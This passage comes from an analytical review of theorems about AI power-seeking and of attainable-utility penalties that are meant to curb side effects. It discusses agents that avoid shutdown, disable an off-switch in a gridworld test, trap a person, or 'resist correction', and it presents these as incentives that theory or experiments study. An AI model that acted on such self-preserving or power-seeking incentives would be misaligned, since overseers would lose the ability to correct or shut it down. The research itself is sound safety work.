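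The goal distribution can explain the conflict in these tests, but physical obstruction can't, because the agents could pass through each other. A state is a pair of positions, and each of the maze's 961 pairs has its own random reward. Harris and Suo note that the person therefore faces a completely different set of rewards each time the AI moves. Hardly any of the sampled goals resemble "be at the exit, wherever the other agent is". If every goal concerned only an agent's own position, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's, and the correlation would be zero.

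When Harris and Suo stopped the agents from sharing a cell, the conflict became weaker for short-sighted agents, because both lost options by standing next to each other, but stronger for far-sighted ones. The AI had the most POWER where it could trap the person in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared quite abruptly as the discount factor increased. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. The corridor result is more convincing, since being able to block someone's way matters for many kinds of goals.

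### From counting goals to predicting them

All these results concern reward functions that an agent could have, whereas people who worry about power-seeking want to know about the goals that AI systems will have. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) connects the two, arguing that since most goals conflict with human ones, a very intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Turner and colleagues were more careful in the original paper. They wrote that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to encourage power-seeking if nothing else is known about it, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. They added that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find.

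Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the inference from how many reward functions favor an action to how likely an agent is to take it. Suppose an agent in the three-exit graph values shutdown at 3, the two states where the left room's options lie at 2 each, the corresponding states on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Across all possible rearrangements of the eight values, shutdown is the best ending for a patient agent in only about 19% of cases. Thorstad accepts that most rearrangements favor staying on, but argues that the agent acts on the values it has, so the count would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Similarly, someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make the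 person more likely to commit one.

Thorstad is right that the theorem needs an extra premise about how agents acquire their goals, but Thorstad's case against that premise is weaker. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn morality well enough from imperfect training, and cites answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. But Turner had already argued in the dissertation that an AI may know what people want and still pursue something else.

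Turner and Tadepalli offer some support for the premise. They speculate that if different training rewards produce different goals, a designer who chooses the wrong reward could end up with any of many power-seeking agents. They also point out that training on a reward shapes a system's behavior without ensuring that the system pursues the reward itself. A distribution over reward functions is therefore not the same as a distribution over the goals of trained systems.

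Another of Thorstad's objections concerns the states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor it over either room. With independent random rewards, three states are enough, because their POWER is 3/4 while that of the right room is 2/3. If real agents would behave this way, designers could easily contain them. If real agents would instead regard all the sheep as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they value, and the argument that they avoid shutdown loses its basis. A defender could reply that the outside world offers far more distinct outcomes than any supply of sheep, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are distinct before applying the theorem.

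Even if agents avoid shutdown, they won't necessarily take control from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad observes that an agent that wants to save whales also benefits from more options, and POWER doesn't distinguish it from a dangerous one.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random. Gallow assigns a value to each outcome, meaning a complete way the world could turn out, under three conditions. Every outcome has the same expected value, values above and below the average are equally likely, and the values of different outcomes are independent. Under these conditions, an agent facing a single decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

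This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' result because the two results concern different questions. Suppose an agent has ten complete plans, each with its own certain outcome, and nine begin with acquiring a tool. Any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, yet the best of the ten begins with the tool nine times out of ten. Gallow finds a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. There is also a bias toward acts that leave less to chance, because averaging over several possible outcomes pulls an act's value toward the middle. If the values follow a bell curve, the value of an act with two equally likely outcomes has 71% of the spread of the value of an act with one certain outcome, so the first act is less often the best choice.

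These biases can conflict, since an agent with more choices ahead is also less predictable. In an online discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow admits having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires, but none toward survival or resources as such, and concludes that assuming random goals gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

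The third condition is the hardest to accept. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips would presumably like a world with a million and one, but the condition rules out this kind of similarity, as do the gridworlds' independent rewards for every state. Gallow asks people who object to the distribution which one they would use instead. Nobody in this dispute has derived one from how AI systems are trained.

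Without an agreed distribution over reward functions, some comparisons of power have no answer. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* questions the assumption, behind the list of states, that an AI's internal model of the world will resemble a human's.

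A designer who uses POWER as a measure doesn't need to settle any of this, because the designer chooses D rather than predicting it. The theorems still matter to that choice, because under a distribution that treats all states alike, a robot rewarded for its own POWER benefits from avoiding shutdown, whatever goals other AI systems have.

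## How goals are counted, split and scaled

A designer with no opinion about which goals matter may weight them all equally to stay neutral. The result still depends on how the designer divides possible wishes into separate goals and on how large a reward each goal offers.

In the vase example, the robot goes around the vase as long as the flowers goal has more than 1/11 of the total weight. Equal weights on the three goals (desk, flowers and clear floor) give the flowers goal 1/3. If the designer lists the desk goal in k versions that differ only in where the robot's head points on arrival, there are k + 2 goals, and equal weights give the flowers goal 1/(k + 2).

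| Versions of the desk goal | Flowers' share | Walking through | Walking around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.933 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.914 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.908 |

The routes tie at nine versions, and at ten the robot breaks the vase, although nothing about the room or its owner has changed. A more patient robot, with γ = 0.99, breaks it only at 100 versions. If the designer squares the values before adding them, as Heitzig and Potham do, five versions are enough for the first robot. Splitting the flower goal into roses, tulips and daisies instead gives the vase extra protection.

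The worst-case rule that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried avoids this problem, because the lowest value stays the same when a goal appears twice. But under that rule, a single absurd goal on the list can decide the outcome. A designer who prefers the average can make the ten desk goals share one goal's weight. To do this, the designer has to recognize them as versions of one goal. This is easy for head positions but harder for "be at the desk" and "be near the window" when the desk stands by the window.

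### Tastes behind a menu

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI researchers did, in work on how people value menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who picks a menu now and an item from it later, and who never minds having extra items. Kreps added a further condition, which amounts to this: if an extra item improves a long menu, it also improves any shorter menu made up of items from the long one. A person whose preferences meet both conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

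V(A) = Σ_s max over x in A of U_s(x)

Here A is the menu, each s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and U_s(x) is the value of item x to someone with taste s. The formula has the same form as the weighted average of optimal values, with the menu corresponding to the outcomes an agent can still reach and each taste to a goal.

Kreps's formula has no separate weights, because U_s already combines how likely a taste is with how much is at stake if it arises. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations of this kind can't distinguish the two. An option-preserving agent's score can't either, because it depends only on the product of a goal's weight and the size of its reward, so a list of weights means little unless the designer also says how large the rewards are. In the vase example, a weight of 0.05 is too low to protect the flowers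 if having them is worth 1, but it is enough if having them is worth 2, because walking around then scores 0.955 and walking through scores 0.95.

*Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) gives conditions under which choices do reveal how likely each taste is. The person must choose among plans that offer different menus in different observable circumstances. Those circumstances must change the likelihood of the tastes in enough different ways, while the stakes stay the same.

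Suppose a household wants flowers on 10% of ordinary days and 50% of holidays. An observer who assumed half the true stakes for flowers would have to double these figures to 20% and 100%. The chance of all other wishes would then fall from 90% to 80% on ordinary days and from 50% to 0% on holidays. No single change in the stakes of the other wishes could explain both drops, so the observer would discover the mistake.

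This method needs evidence about real people's choices. No such evidence exists for hypothetical goals, like a random reward assigned to each state, so a designer has to set their scale by convention.

### Counting the options

Other economists tried to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, apart from anyone's tastes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three plausible axioms:

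- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves any choice.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Under these axioms, a menu with only tea ties with a menu with only coffee, and adding juice to both keeps them tied. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same size tie. Since two items beat one, similar reasoning shows that any longer menu beats any shorter one. Counting items is therefore the only ranking that satisfies the axioms, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves call it naive.

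They also supplied an objection to it. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts their example of a traveler who can already take a blue car and then gains the option of a red one. If freedom is measured by counting options, the red car adds as much as a train would. The ten versions of the desk goal are like cars in ten colors.

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the axiom that all sets with only one option offer the same freedom. If a person would rather walk home normally than hop home on one leg, Sen thought it absurd to say that they have as much effective freedom when they may only hop as when they may only walk, because freedom depends on the person's own preferences.

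Jones and Sugden had already suggested in 1982 that preferences should decide which options count, though not necessarily the chooser's own. On their view, an option adds to a menu only if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else there. This principle conflicts with the axiom that all single-item menus offer equal freedom. Adding walking to a menu that offers only hopping increases freedom, because a reasonable person would prefer to walk. Adding hopping to a menu that offers only walking leaves freedom unchanged, because no reasonable person would prefer to hop. So walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone.

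This principle would remove the robot's different head positions from the list if no reasonable person cared about them. But it doesn't account for how much people care. If one reasonable person slightly prefers the robot to face the window, that version counts as much as the flowers do. The designer also has to decide which preferences are reasonable, so the measure no longer avoids judgments about human values.

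### Counting shared features once

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a repair that uses similarity instead of preference. They sort the options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and count the fewest groups needed. A red car and a blue car then count as one option. If red resembles orange and orange resembles yellow, but red does not resemble yellow, the three colors need two groups. This method treats any two options as either similar or not, so it can't record that a bus is more like a car than a bicycle is.

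Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, allow for degrees of similarity. They give a weight to each attribute an object can have, and measure a set's diversity by adding the weights of all the attributes found in it. Each attribute counts once, however many objects share it. In their example, whales and rhinos are both mammals, while sharks are fish. Suppose that each animal's own features have a total weight of 3, and that being a mammal has a weight of 1. A whale and a shark together have a diversity of 4 + 3 = 7. A whale and a rhino also have a diversity of 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, because the mammal attribute counts only once, even though a rhino alone scores higher than a shark. An animal also adds less to a large collection than to a small one, because the large collection is more likely to have its attributes already.

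In the vase example, this approach would give a weight of 1 to being at the desk, plus perhaps 0.01 for each head position. If the flowers and the clear floor each have a weight of 1, it would take more than 800 head positions to make the robot break the vase, compared with ten before.

The designer must still choose a weight for each attribute. Nehring and Puppe note in *Diversity* that n objects have 2^n − 1 possible attributes, one for each group of objects that could share something, so ten goals have 1,023. Specifying how different each pair of goals is would be easier, since ten goals need at most 90 numbers, but these determine the diversity of larger sets only when the attributes have a suitable structure.

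An evolutionary tree is suitable because its categories never partly overlap. The attributes can also be suitable if the objects form a line and only neighbors share attributes. For example, if living in the ocean also counts as an attribute, the whale is between the rhino, which is also a mammal, and the shark, which also lives in the ocean. There is no obvious reason for household goals to form a tree or a line.

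### What a reward can depend on

The same dispute about counting arises in the theory of power-seeking, where researchers count the reward functions that favor one action over another. Turner examined an agent that can go left, where it can reach two end states, or right, where it can reach three. If every end state has an independent random reward, the best end state is on the right three times in five.

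Designers usually reward features, such as points in a game or a solved puzzle, rather than each state separately. In Turner's example, each end state has a shape, and the reward depends only on the shape. The left side has one shape and the right side has two, so the best shape is on the right two times in three. If instead the three states on the right shared one shape and the two on the left each had their own, the best shape would be on the left two times in three. The agent can make the same moves in both cases.

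Features can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse a tendency to keep options open. Turner notes that if the only features are being alive and being dead, random weights are equally likely to favor either one. With a separate reward for every state, survival might have an advantage of 1,000 to 1 or more.

Whether the weights are positive or negative also matters. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end. If all the weights are negative, the agent can spend what it has, so it has little reason to build up control of the map. A reader replied that an agent with a large initial stock might attack an opponent to stop interference with its spending, and Turner agreed that this would happen in some games.

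Features solve the splitting problem only if they match the distinctions people care about. A feature for being at the desk would merge all the head positions, but a feature for "objects on the floor" that counted shards and vases alike would merge the outcome the owner wants with the accident.

### Rewards for whole histories

The count changes even more if goals can depend on the whole sequence of events instead of its result. In another of Turner's examples, an agent flips one pixel at each step on a screen with a few pixels. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, the screen freezes and its later actions have no effect.

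With four pixels and ten steps, any first move that doesn't freeze the screen leaves nine more flips, each of any of the four pixels, so 4⁹ = 262,144 different sequences of images can follow. These sequences can end in only eight different images, because ten flips always change an even number of pixels. The table compares freezing the screen with flipping another particular pixel, assuming that every possibility has an independent random value and that the record shows whether the screen froze.

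| What the goal concerns | Possibilities after freezing | Possibilities after another move | Goals that favor keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Whole sequence of images | 1 | 262,144 | 99.9996% |
| Images and the agent's actions | 262,144 | 262,144 | 50% |

A frozen screen still lets the agent choose which buttons to press. If goals can reward particular button presses, there are as many distinct futures with a frozen screen as with a working one. Instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favor keeping control, then disappears. Turner expects optimal behavior for such goals to look like random twitching.

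A similar result holds for POWER, the normalized average that Turner and colleagues defined. In a world shaped like an evenly branching tree, every state leads to the same number of new states, and no two routes ever meet. If each state has an independent random reward, every branch has the same prospects, so POWER is equal everywhere. A robot rewarded for its own POWER would have no reason to avoid breaking the vase, because breaking it would leave just as many possible futures.

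An ordinary room becomes such a tree if its description includes a complete log of the robot's actions. In an online discussion with Turner, a commenter pointed out that this can happen without a deliberate log, whenever the present state is detailed enough to work out what the agent did earlier. A precise physical model could meet this condition, since actions leave traces in the positions of atoms.

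Turner replied that the log is unusual because it is assumed to keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, which a security camera in the room would not do. The commenter answered that the agent could instead be alive but confined to a small box, where its movements would still leave traces. They agreed on the mathematics. Turner's main point was that the original incentives remain if goals depend only on the room and not on the log.

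Turner later called this line of work practically irrelevant to alignment, because trained systems don't necessarily pursue their training rewards. But a designer who uses POWER as a score still has to decide what the rewards it averages over can depend on, and a more detailed description of the world can make the score less useful.

### A standard set of goals

Heitzig and Potham recognize the splitting problem in their own measure of human power, which adds up how well a person can attain each possible goal. They require the result to depend only on how many goals the person can attain and how well, so that no goal counts for more because of what it is. But a goal can still count for more if it is listed in several versions. Someone who can surely attain one goal has 0 bits of power. If the list contains eight versions of that goal, the same person has 3 bits, more than someone who can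 attain four quite different goals.

They warn that some goals may have many more variations than others, or be much broader, and that someone could manipulate the list of goals. A convenient but inaccurate set of goals could also lead to what they call wishful thinking, where a system appears to empower people but doesn't.

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving a canonical set of goals from the model of the world instead of listing goals separately. In a tree-shaped world, each state becomes one goal, and the person's power has a simple recursive formula. If all moves are reliable and there is almost no discounting, the power in a state is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states reachable from it, including itself. For worlds where different routes can lead to the same state, they suggest the same formula but interpret each goal as a particular course of events.

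This prevents a designer from listing the desk ten times, but it brings back the problem with histories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example compares seven useless switches with an interface to four real goals. The switchboard allows 585 possible courses of events (1 + 8 + 64 + 512, including those that stop early), or 9.2 bits of power. The goal interface allows at most 28, or 4.8 bits, so a robot using these canonical goals would give the person the switches.

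Treating each physical state as a goal, regardless of how it was reached, does not solve this either. Suppose a robot can put an intact vase in any of eight places in one step. It can also break the vase in one step and then arrange the three pieces among the same eight places in three more steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible arrangements. With γ = 0.9, the total value of these goals is 343 while the vase is intact and 373 after it breaks. The robot loses the eight intact states by breaking the vase, but it gets one step closer to the 512 broken ones. A more patient robot, with γ = 0.99, would leave this vase intact but would still break one that shatters into four pieces.

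The designer can reduce the number of broken states by describing all the shards as a single heap. But choosing how finely to describe shards and vases is another way of choosing weights. Heitzig and Potham include the world model's level of detail among the things independent critics should test.

### Shorter descriptions and equal scales

Weighting goals by simplicity handles splitting better. Each goal gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is the number of bits in its shortest description in some chosen language, so every extra bit halves the weight. Specifying one of k head positions takes about log₂ k extra bits, so each version of the desk goal has about 1/k of the original's weight, and together the versions add no more than the original had. If the desk, flower and clear-floor goals have equally long descriptions, the flower goal keeps at least a quarter of the weight no matter how many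 versions of the desk goal there are.

The difficulty is choosing the language. If the description of the flower goal is three bits longer than the others, the flower goal has an eighth of the weight of each other goal. Its share is then about 6%, and the robot breaks the vase even if no goals are split. A language made for controlling a robot might well need only a few bits to describe positions and many more to describe flowers.

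The commenter who raised the problem of action logs proposed simplicity weighting to Turner as part of the answer. Turner agreed that POWER could be calculated this way but doubted that it would have the desired effect, since many simple rewards refer to past actions. The commenter replied that simple rewards are rare among those that depend on past actions, because most need very long descriptions. Neither worked out the resulting weights, so the exchange does not settle whether simplicity weighting restores the incentive to keep options open.

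Normalizing the rewards addresses the problem of stakes that Kreps's formula leaves open. Heitzig and Potham score each goal from 0 to 1 by how well a person can attain it. They point out that this prevents a "utility monster", a goal or person with unlimited rewards, from dominating the total. But if the desk goal is listed in ten versions, it still counts ten times.

Goals can also be put on the same scale in more than one way. The original vase example gives a reward of 1 for attaining each goal. A designer could instead rescale each goal so that the better of the two routes scores 1 and the worse scores 0. Walking through the vase is better for the desk and for the clear floor, so it would score 0.67 on average, while walking around would score 0.33. The robot would break the vase even with three equally weighted goals, because a one-step delay would count as much as the permanent loss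 of the flowers.

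## Penalties based on randomly chosen reward functions

A designer might prefer to draw goals at random because it is hard to list meaningful goals, split them sensibly and put them on one scale. Turner and colleagues used randomly drawn goals in their 2019 paper on conservative agency, which introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP). An AUP agent earns the reward for its task, minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

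### One step of the penalty

The penalty compares Q-values. The Q-value Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward for goal i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and pursues i as well as possible from then on. It differs from the optimal value only in fixing the first action. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the agent's reward for one step is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

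Here R is the task reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The division expresses the change as a share of what the agent could attain after waiting, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten does not change the penalty. But one auxiliary goal with much larger rewards than the others would still dominate both sums.

In an invented example, a robot that takes the shortest route to its goal pushes a crate into a corner and can't pull it out again. The designer has drawn three auxiliary reward functions at random. For each one, the table gives the highest reward per step that a very patient robot could still sustain in the long run.

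| Auxiliary reward function | After waiting | After pushing the crate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The second function gives its highest reward to a state with the crate in the corner, so the push doesn't change what the robot could attain under it. In total, the push changes 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%, of what the robot could attain. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the penalty is 0.25. It applies only once, because afterward the crate stays in the corner whether the robot acts or not.

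The robot is also penalized for reaching the goal. Doing so ends the episode, and the robot can't earn any auxiliary reward after that, so the penalty equals λ. This reduces the task reward of 1 to a net 0.33. The direct route yields about 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08, while a short detour yields almost 0.33. With λ above 1, the penalty for finishing the task would exceed the reward, and agents with this setting never finished in the experiments.

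### Why the discount factor matters

The detour's penalty is small only because ordinary steps barely change the auxiliary values. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) proved a limit on these changes. Suppose an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps. Then, for any reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, the states' optimal values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). For a step that the agent can immediately undo, k is 1 and the limit is 1. At γ = 0.996, a goal's optimal value can be as high as 250, so the change is at most 0.4% of the possible range. In the crate example, the penalty and delay from a detour of two extra steps would together lower the robot's return by less than 0.01.

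At γ = 0.5, the limit for one step is still 1, but the highest possible value is only 2. Half the weight falls on the first reward, and 99.9% on the first ten. The auxiliary values mostly reflect the random numbers in the cells nearest the robot, so they change whenever it moves. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors substantially penalized movement for this reason. In the crate task, performance was best at a γ of about 0.996 and declined closer to 1 because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

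Two designers can draw the same random rewards and still protect different things if they choose different discount factors. With a low discount factor, the penalty protects the robot's present surroundings, while with a high one, it protects the set of states the robot can eventually reach.

### Five gridworlds

The 2019 study used five small worlds made of square cells. The robot could move in four directions or do nothing, and most episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Each world had one side effect to avoid:

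- In Options, the robot could push a crate into a corner on the way to its goal.
- In Damage, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth, which removed the person.
- In Correction, it would shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. The best outcome was to leave the switch alone and not finish the task.
- In Offset, it earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The side effect was putting the vase back afterward.
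- In Interference, it could stop a pallet that was on its way to a person.

Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards independently for each state, uniformly between 0 and 1. They used 30 reward functions by default. The robot learned their Q-values in 6,000 episodes, acting randomly for the first 4,000. The robot's reward had no explicit term for the side effect, but the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score whenever the side effect occurred.

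They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Full AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which at each step compares acting with doing nothing from the present state. A starting-state baseline compares the present state with the state at the beginning of the episode, and an inaction baseline compares it with the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. Full AUP also uses a perfect model of the world to simulate an action followed by several steps of doing nothing, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout.

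| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without lookahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty for decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
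| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

### What caused the failures

All five versions of AUP used the same learned auxiliary values, so their failures can't come from the choice of goals.

The starting-state baseline failed Interference because the pallet's movement counted as a change from the starting state, so the robot could reduce its penalty by blocking the pallet. The inaction baseline failed Offset because the vase breaks in the world where the robot never acts. After the rescue, the robot's auxiliary values differed at every step from their values in that world, so it collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, which removes this incentive to undo it.

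In Correction, the version that penalized only decreases in the auxiliary values gave the robot no reason to leave the off-switch alone, since avoiding shutdown raises those values. The version without lookahead also penalized increases, but it greatly underestimated this one. If the only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step that the robot remains on, then at γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the robot can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, although shutdown would eliminate all future reward for that goal. If the robot instead simulates waiting until the shutdown has happened, the difference is about 250. The starting-state version failed Correction for a similar reason, because at the start of the episode the robot could still plan to disable the switch.

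Relative reachability, a penalty on making states harder to reach, uses a different set of goals, one for each state. But the version tested also used the inaction baseline and penalized only decreases. It failed two tests, and those choices caused the same two failures in AUP. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized absolute changes, but they did not run that version. No run changed only the goals, so the table shows at most that penalties based on two very different goal distributions both protected the crate and the person.

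### Why five random goals were enough

The number of auxiliary goals matters less than the distribution they come from. In the dissertation, Turner shows that the average change over a random sample of goals estimates the average change over the whole distribution. Drawing more goals makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't alter what it measures.

In the 2019 study, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the optimal values of different goals are correlated. They argued that without this correlation, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

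Simple probability may explain much of this result. Suppose pushing the crate puts half of all states out of reach. A patient agent with independent random rewards loses value whenever its best state was in that half, which happens for half of all reward functions. The chance that the agent loses no value under any of five reward functions is then 1 in 32. If the push puts 1% of states out of reach, that chance rises to 95%. Small worlds with one movable object are an easy test for this method because one mistake with that object affects a large share of the states.

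The penalty also shrinks in larger worlds. As with POWER, the best of k random rewards averages k/(k + 1), so losing half of ten states lowers the average by about 8%, but losing half of 1,000 lowers it by only 0.1%. At λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, losing those 500 states lowers the robot's score by about 0.0007, while reaching the goal one step later lowers it by 0.0013, so the robot would give up the states to save a step. Raising λ would help little, because above 1 the robot stops finishing its task.

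### Goals revealed later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tried to derive the right penalty from a model of correction. In their model, a person draws the true reward function from a distribution D and has probability p of revealing it to the agent at each step. Until it is revealed, the agent should maximize a mixture of the average reward under D and its average optimal value under D. They also write this objective as a task reward minus p/(1 − p) times a penalty for losing average optimal value relative to inaction. The penalty's weight is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.1. It approaches 0 as p does, so Turner's conclusion in the dissertation that the weight grows without limit is a slip.

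The derived penalty resembles AUP but would produce different behavior. It averages over goals before comparing, so gains on some goals can offset losses on others. It compares against a baseline that is the same whatever the agent does and therefore does not affect the agent's choices. In effect, the penalty rewards the agent for its own average ability, and Turner and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded this way may prevent people from correcting it. They leave open under what conditions AUP itself would solve the problem.

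They also tested AUP in Options and Damage on goals it had not seen. The agent acted for ten steps, then learned the true goal and pursued it optimally. Turner reports the results for 1,000 random reward functions, drawn in the same way as the auxiliary ones. In Options, the AUP agent did better than an unpenalized agent on 78% of them. In Damage, it did better on only 49%, and the median difference was close to zero. Turner does not know why the two worlds differ. Perhaps the pacing person keeps the state changing. With the person gone, the robot could stay in its favorite state, which would make up for having fewer states to choose from.

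The result in Damage is a problem for the idea that values rise and fall together. If they did, removing a person should have set back most random goals, but it didn't. AUP still protected the person, probably because it compares each goal with its own baseline and doesn't let gains cancel losses.

The researchers also tried a goal they wrote themselves, which gave 1 point for being at the destination and −2 for the side effect. AUP was ahead by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When they reversed the signs, so that the side effect became desirable, AUP was behind by only 2 and 20 points. It had avoided the side effect without losing the ability to cause it later. The large advantages are less informative because the researchers had designed AUP to pass these tests.

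### One auxiliary goal in a larger world

The 2020 study moved from worlds with dozens of states to one with billions. It used *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy cells. It can also disrupt a moving pattern just by coming near, because the cells around the agent stop changing.

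Turner and colleagues used four tasks. Three reward the agent for building gray patterns in marked areas, and one rewards it for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds roughly 4 points.

Random rewards for billions of states would have been far too hard to learn. The researchers instead trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture of the game and then tries to reconstruct it. They limited the compressed version to one number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent first collected 100,000 pictures by acting randomly. It learned the Q-values of the auxiliary reward for a million steps, then learned the task for another 3.9 million with a penalty whose strength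 rose gradually. For comparison, a simpler version replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the picture's brightness values.

The table gives the side effects as a share of those caused by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, autoencoder | Side effects, random sum | Task reward, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | 27.8% | well above the autoencoder's | higher |
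| Build patterns (more green cells) | 63% | slightly above the autoencoder's | lower |
| Build patterns (with cells appearing at random) | 39% | 52% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about 100% | about the same |

The random sum was worse than the autoencoder at preventing side effects on all four tasks, though it did reasonably well on the one where new cells appeared at random. The paper describes its performance on that task inconsistently, first as extremely poor, then later in the same paragraph as earning as much reward as the autoencoder version with 48% fewer side effects than no penalty.

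Turner and colleagues also tried a penalty on any difference from the initial grid. It protected the green cells better than AUP in two of the static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. This comparison favors the simple penalty, because the side-effect score also measures change. In tasks where new cells kept appearing, the simple penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. AUP penalized the agent only slightly for pushing crates, since it could push them back.

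In two of the tasks, the penalized agent earned more reward than the unpenalized one, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. Their claim may still hold for perfect agents. The penalized agent also learned faster once the penalty began. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. If so, part of AUP's success has nothing to do with preserving options.

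How much AUP helps also depends on the levels. In later runs on the easy building task, with new levels and the same default settings, the AUP agent caused just over half the unpenalized agent's side effects, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment. It earned 98% of the reward.

### More goals, worse results

In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting the task. In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well, but four and eight gave poor results. The researchers were surprised and had no explanation.

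The paper's description of the setup suggests an explanation. These runs kept the autoencoder's default of one number per picture, and with that setting the auxiliary reward is the autoencoder's output. The extra goals would then have been copies of the first, at most rescaled, with a separately trained network estimating the values of each copy. If so, the runs compared one noisy estimate with several noisy estimates of the same thing and can't show whether a more varied set of goals would help.

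Other runs used richer goals, which combined 4, 16 or 64 numbers per picture. In most settings, using more numbers led to more side effects. Turner and colleagues found that the agent had more trouble learning such goals, so its estimates of their values were presumably worse. In a large world, a goal can therefore fail to measure damage because the agent can't learn the goal's values, even if perfect values would have reflected the damage.

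### Are optimal values correlated?

Turner and colleagues explain why a single goal works with the same hypothesis they offered in 2019. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value for a wide range of goals, and that a state's optimal value is heavily correlated across reward functions. A penalty based on almost any one goal would then reflect the damage. They add that this might explain why other researchers were able to train one network to estimate the values of many goals.

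Both experiments measured side effects rather than the correlation, and several other things could have reduced the side effects. The autoencoder's reward was also not an arbitrary goal. Although it wasn't chosen to protect green cells, training had made it the single number that best describes how pictures differ, and the pictures include green cells. The random sum was closer to an arbitrary goal, and it did worse. If the same states were valuable for nearly all goals, the choice of reward should have made less difference, although errors in learning could account for some of the gap.

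Even a strong correlation across all states might not be enough. Two goals could both rank the middle of a maze above a dead end but place different values on keeping a vase intact. The penalty's effectiveness depends on whether the few actions that badly damage the true goal also change how well the auxiliary goals can be achieved. Researchers could check this directly in a small world by computing optimal values before and after each harmful action, for many random goals and for some that people actually hold. The 2022 test came close to this, and its results differed between the two worlds.

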